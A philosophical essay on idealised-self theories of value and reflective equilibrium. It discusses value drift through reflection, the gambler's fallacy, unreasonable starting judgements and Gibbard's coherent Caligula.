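An agent with no teacher might try to learn from a better version of herself. On a popular view in ethics, what is valuable for a person is whatever she would value under ideal conditions, perhaps if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned without mistakes and had as much time as she needed. By this standard, Emmy's present opinions can be wrong even if there are no moral truths independent of her.

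But there are many ways to idealise a person. Suppose one version of Emmy spends a century reading alone in a library, another spends it living with people all over the world, and both end up knowing all the facts. The first might still care most about understanding the universe and the second about relieving suffering. They could not settle this disagreement by learning more facts.

We could ask each Emmy which procedure was better, but each would probably recommend her own. The one from the library would say that company makes people conform, and the other would say that solitude makes them cold. Even a procedure that brainwashed Emmy into loving bricks could leave her grateful for it.

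We could instead ask the present Emmy which procedure she trusts, but her answer will reflect how much she now values independence, sympathy and experience. Her values would then determine which idealised self has authority over her values. Since she might choose badly, we could ask which procedure she would choose under ideal conditions, but we would first have to say which conditions are ideal.

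The problem would matter less if most reasonable procedures led to similar values. Both idealised Emmys might agree that torture is bad and friendship is good, and the actual Emmy could then rely on these conclusions without choosing between the two idealised versions. Where they disagreed, she would have to choose, and she could not treat the choice as a discovery of what she had valued all along.

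### Reflection changes the agent

An idealised self would, like Alexei, be outside Emmy's world, with unlimited time and nothing at stake. Emmy has to reflect with her own brain, and reflecting changes it. After a year in the library, she may have new friends, new habits and less patience with people who don't read. When she then approves of how the year changed her, she is using judgment that the year has shaped.

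One reader of *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* points out that an embedded agent has to see itself as made of parts that might be broken, so it must be able to revise any of them, including the parts it uses to decide on revisions. Another reader worries that a system that can edit the part of itself that evaluates changes may accidentally lose its ability to make further good ones. The realistic chess agent avoided such accidents by evaluating every change with its original utility function, but Emmy is reflecting because she doubts her original values.

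The formal model avoids part of this problem by assuming that the agent remembers its initial commitments perfectly. Suppose Emmy forgets hers, and at each round compares her new commitments with those from the round before. Rejecting four of them at once would lower her score by 0.1 × (4/7)<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.033. If she rejects one in each of four rounds, the comparison lowers her score by at most about 0.002 per round. She could therefore drift far from her initial commitments for small gains in simplicity, although she would have refused to make the whole change at once.

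A diary, or friends who remember what she used to care about, would let her compare her earlier values with her current ones and ask whether she had good reasons for the changes. She could not do this if she remembered only the last step. The comparison would not show that her earlier values were better, since people sometimes improve gradually.

### The gambler's fallacy

In 1980 the philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett argued that bad reasoning can be in reflective equilibrium. Suppose a roulette wheel has come up red five times in a row, and a gambler concludes that black is now more likely than before. He also accepts the general rule that long runs are likely to end. The rule and the inference support each other, as Goodman required, but the inference is still a mistake.

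This is a strong objection to narrow equilibrium. To reach a wide equilibrium, the gambler would also have to consider probability theory and the evidence for it. On a fair wheel with 18 black pockets out of 37, the probability of black is 18/37 after any run. If he looked up what followed 1,000 runs of five reds, he should find black about 486 times, no more often than usual.

He may not learn this from his losses. On such a wheel, a bet on black loses 1/37 of the stake on average, whether he makes it after a run of reds or at random, so he does no worse than other gamblers who bet the same amounts. A determined believer could even interpret the records by his own rule and conclude that black is overdue after so many losses, in which case he would be coherent but still wrong about the wheel.

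Stich and Nisbett suggested that the equilibrium of experts matters, rather than the gambler's. This is good advice about roulette, because we can identify the experts by how well they predict the results. It is harder to apply to ultimate aims, because we would need to know what makes a choice of aims successful before we could decide who is an expert on what to want.

### Unreasonable starting points

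Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) object that considered judgements can be unreasonable from the start. A person could be calm, well informed and disinterested, yet confident that morality requires killing people at random. This judgement would meet Rawls's conditions, and the person might reach an equilibrium that preserves it.

Most defenders of reflective equilibrium refuse to exclude unreasonable judgements at the start, because that would require a standard of reasonableness, and they think we should examine any such standard along with everything else. Most people who considered the arguments against random killing would stop endorsing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports a comparison with science. A scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism may follow every procedure and still reach absurd conclusions, and we do not usually blame the procedures.

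The comparison is helpful but incomplete. We can say the creationist is wrong because there is a fact about the age of the Earth, and other scientists can show us their evidence for it. A realist can say something similar about random killing, but someone who thinks equilibrium is the source of value cannot, because on that view the killer has done everything that could make her judgement correct for her.

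Scanlon offers a way to use the method without accepting the killer's conclusion. He argues that we can agree that someone has searched for equilibrium conscientiously and still deny that her principles are justified. We would be relying on our own judgement that killing at random is wrong. That seems reasonable, but it means that reaching equilibrium is not enough to justify a principle.

### The coherent Caligula

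Allan Gibbard illustrates this problem with an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose one basic aim is to make other people suffer. This Caligula knows all the facts, including how his victims feel. His preferences satisfy the axioms, and his principles match his judgements about every case. If an agent's aims need only be coherent, he has no reason to stop.

Some philosophers have hoped to find a hidden contradiction in someone like Caligula. He minds his own pain, so perhaps he should admit that pain is bad for everyone. But he can agree that his victims' pain is bad for them, since this is why he inflicts it. To show that he is inconsistent, we would have to show that he must care about what is bad for them, and he denies that he must.

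Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from their own values, and accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula would therefore have most reason to torture people. Street thinks this seems less absurd once we imagine him in detail, because he would be extremely unlike any human being. Real people who are cruel nearly always care about other things too, such as their families, their reputations or being fair, and these can give them reasons to stop. We also have excellent reasons to lock Caligula up, whatever his own reasons are.

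This position is consistent, and it describes most actual arguments about cruelty fairly well, since we usually try to change a cruel person's mind by appealing to something he already cares about. But it implies that Caligula makes no mistake, and many people are more confident that he does than they are in any theory of reasons. Reflective equilibrium allows them to give this judgement great weight and reject Street's theory because of it. They would then have to explain what Caligula has got wrong and how he could find out, since he has already heard every argument they could offer.
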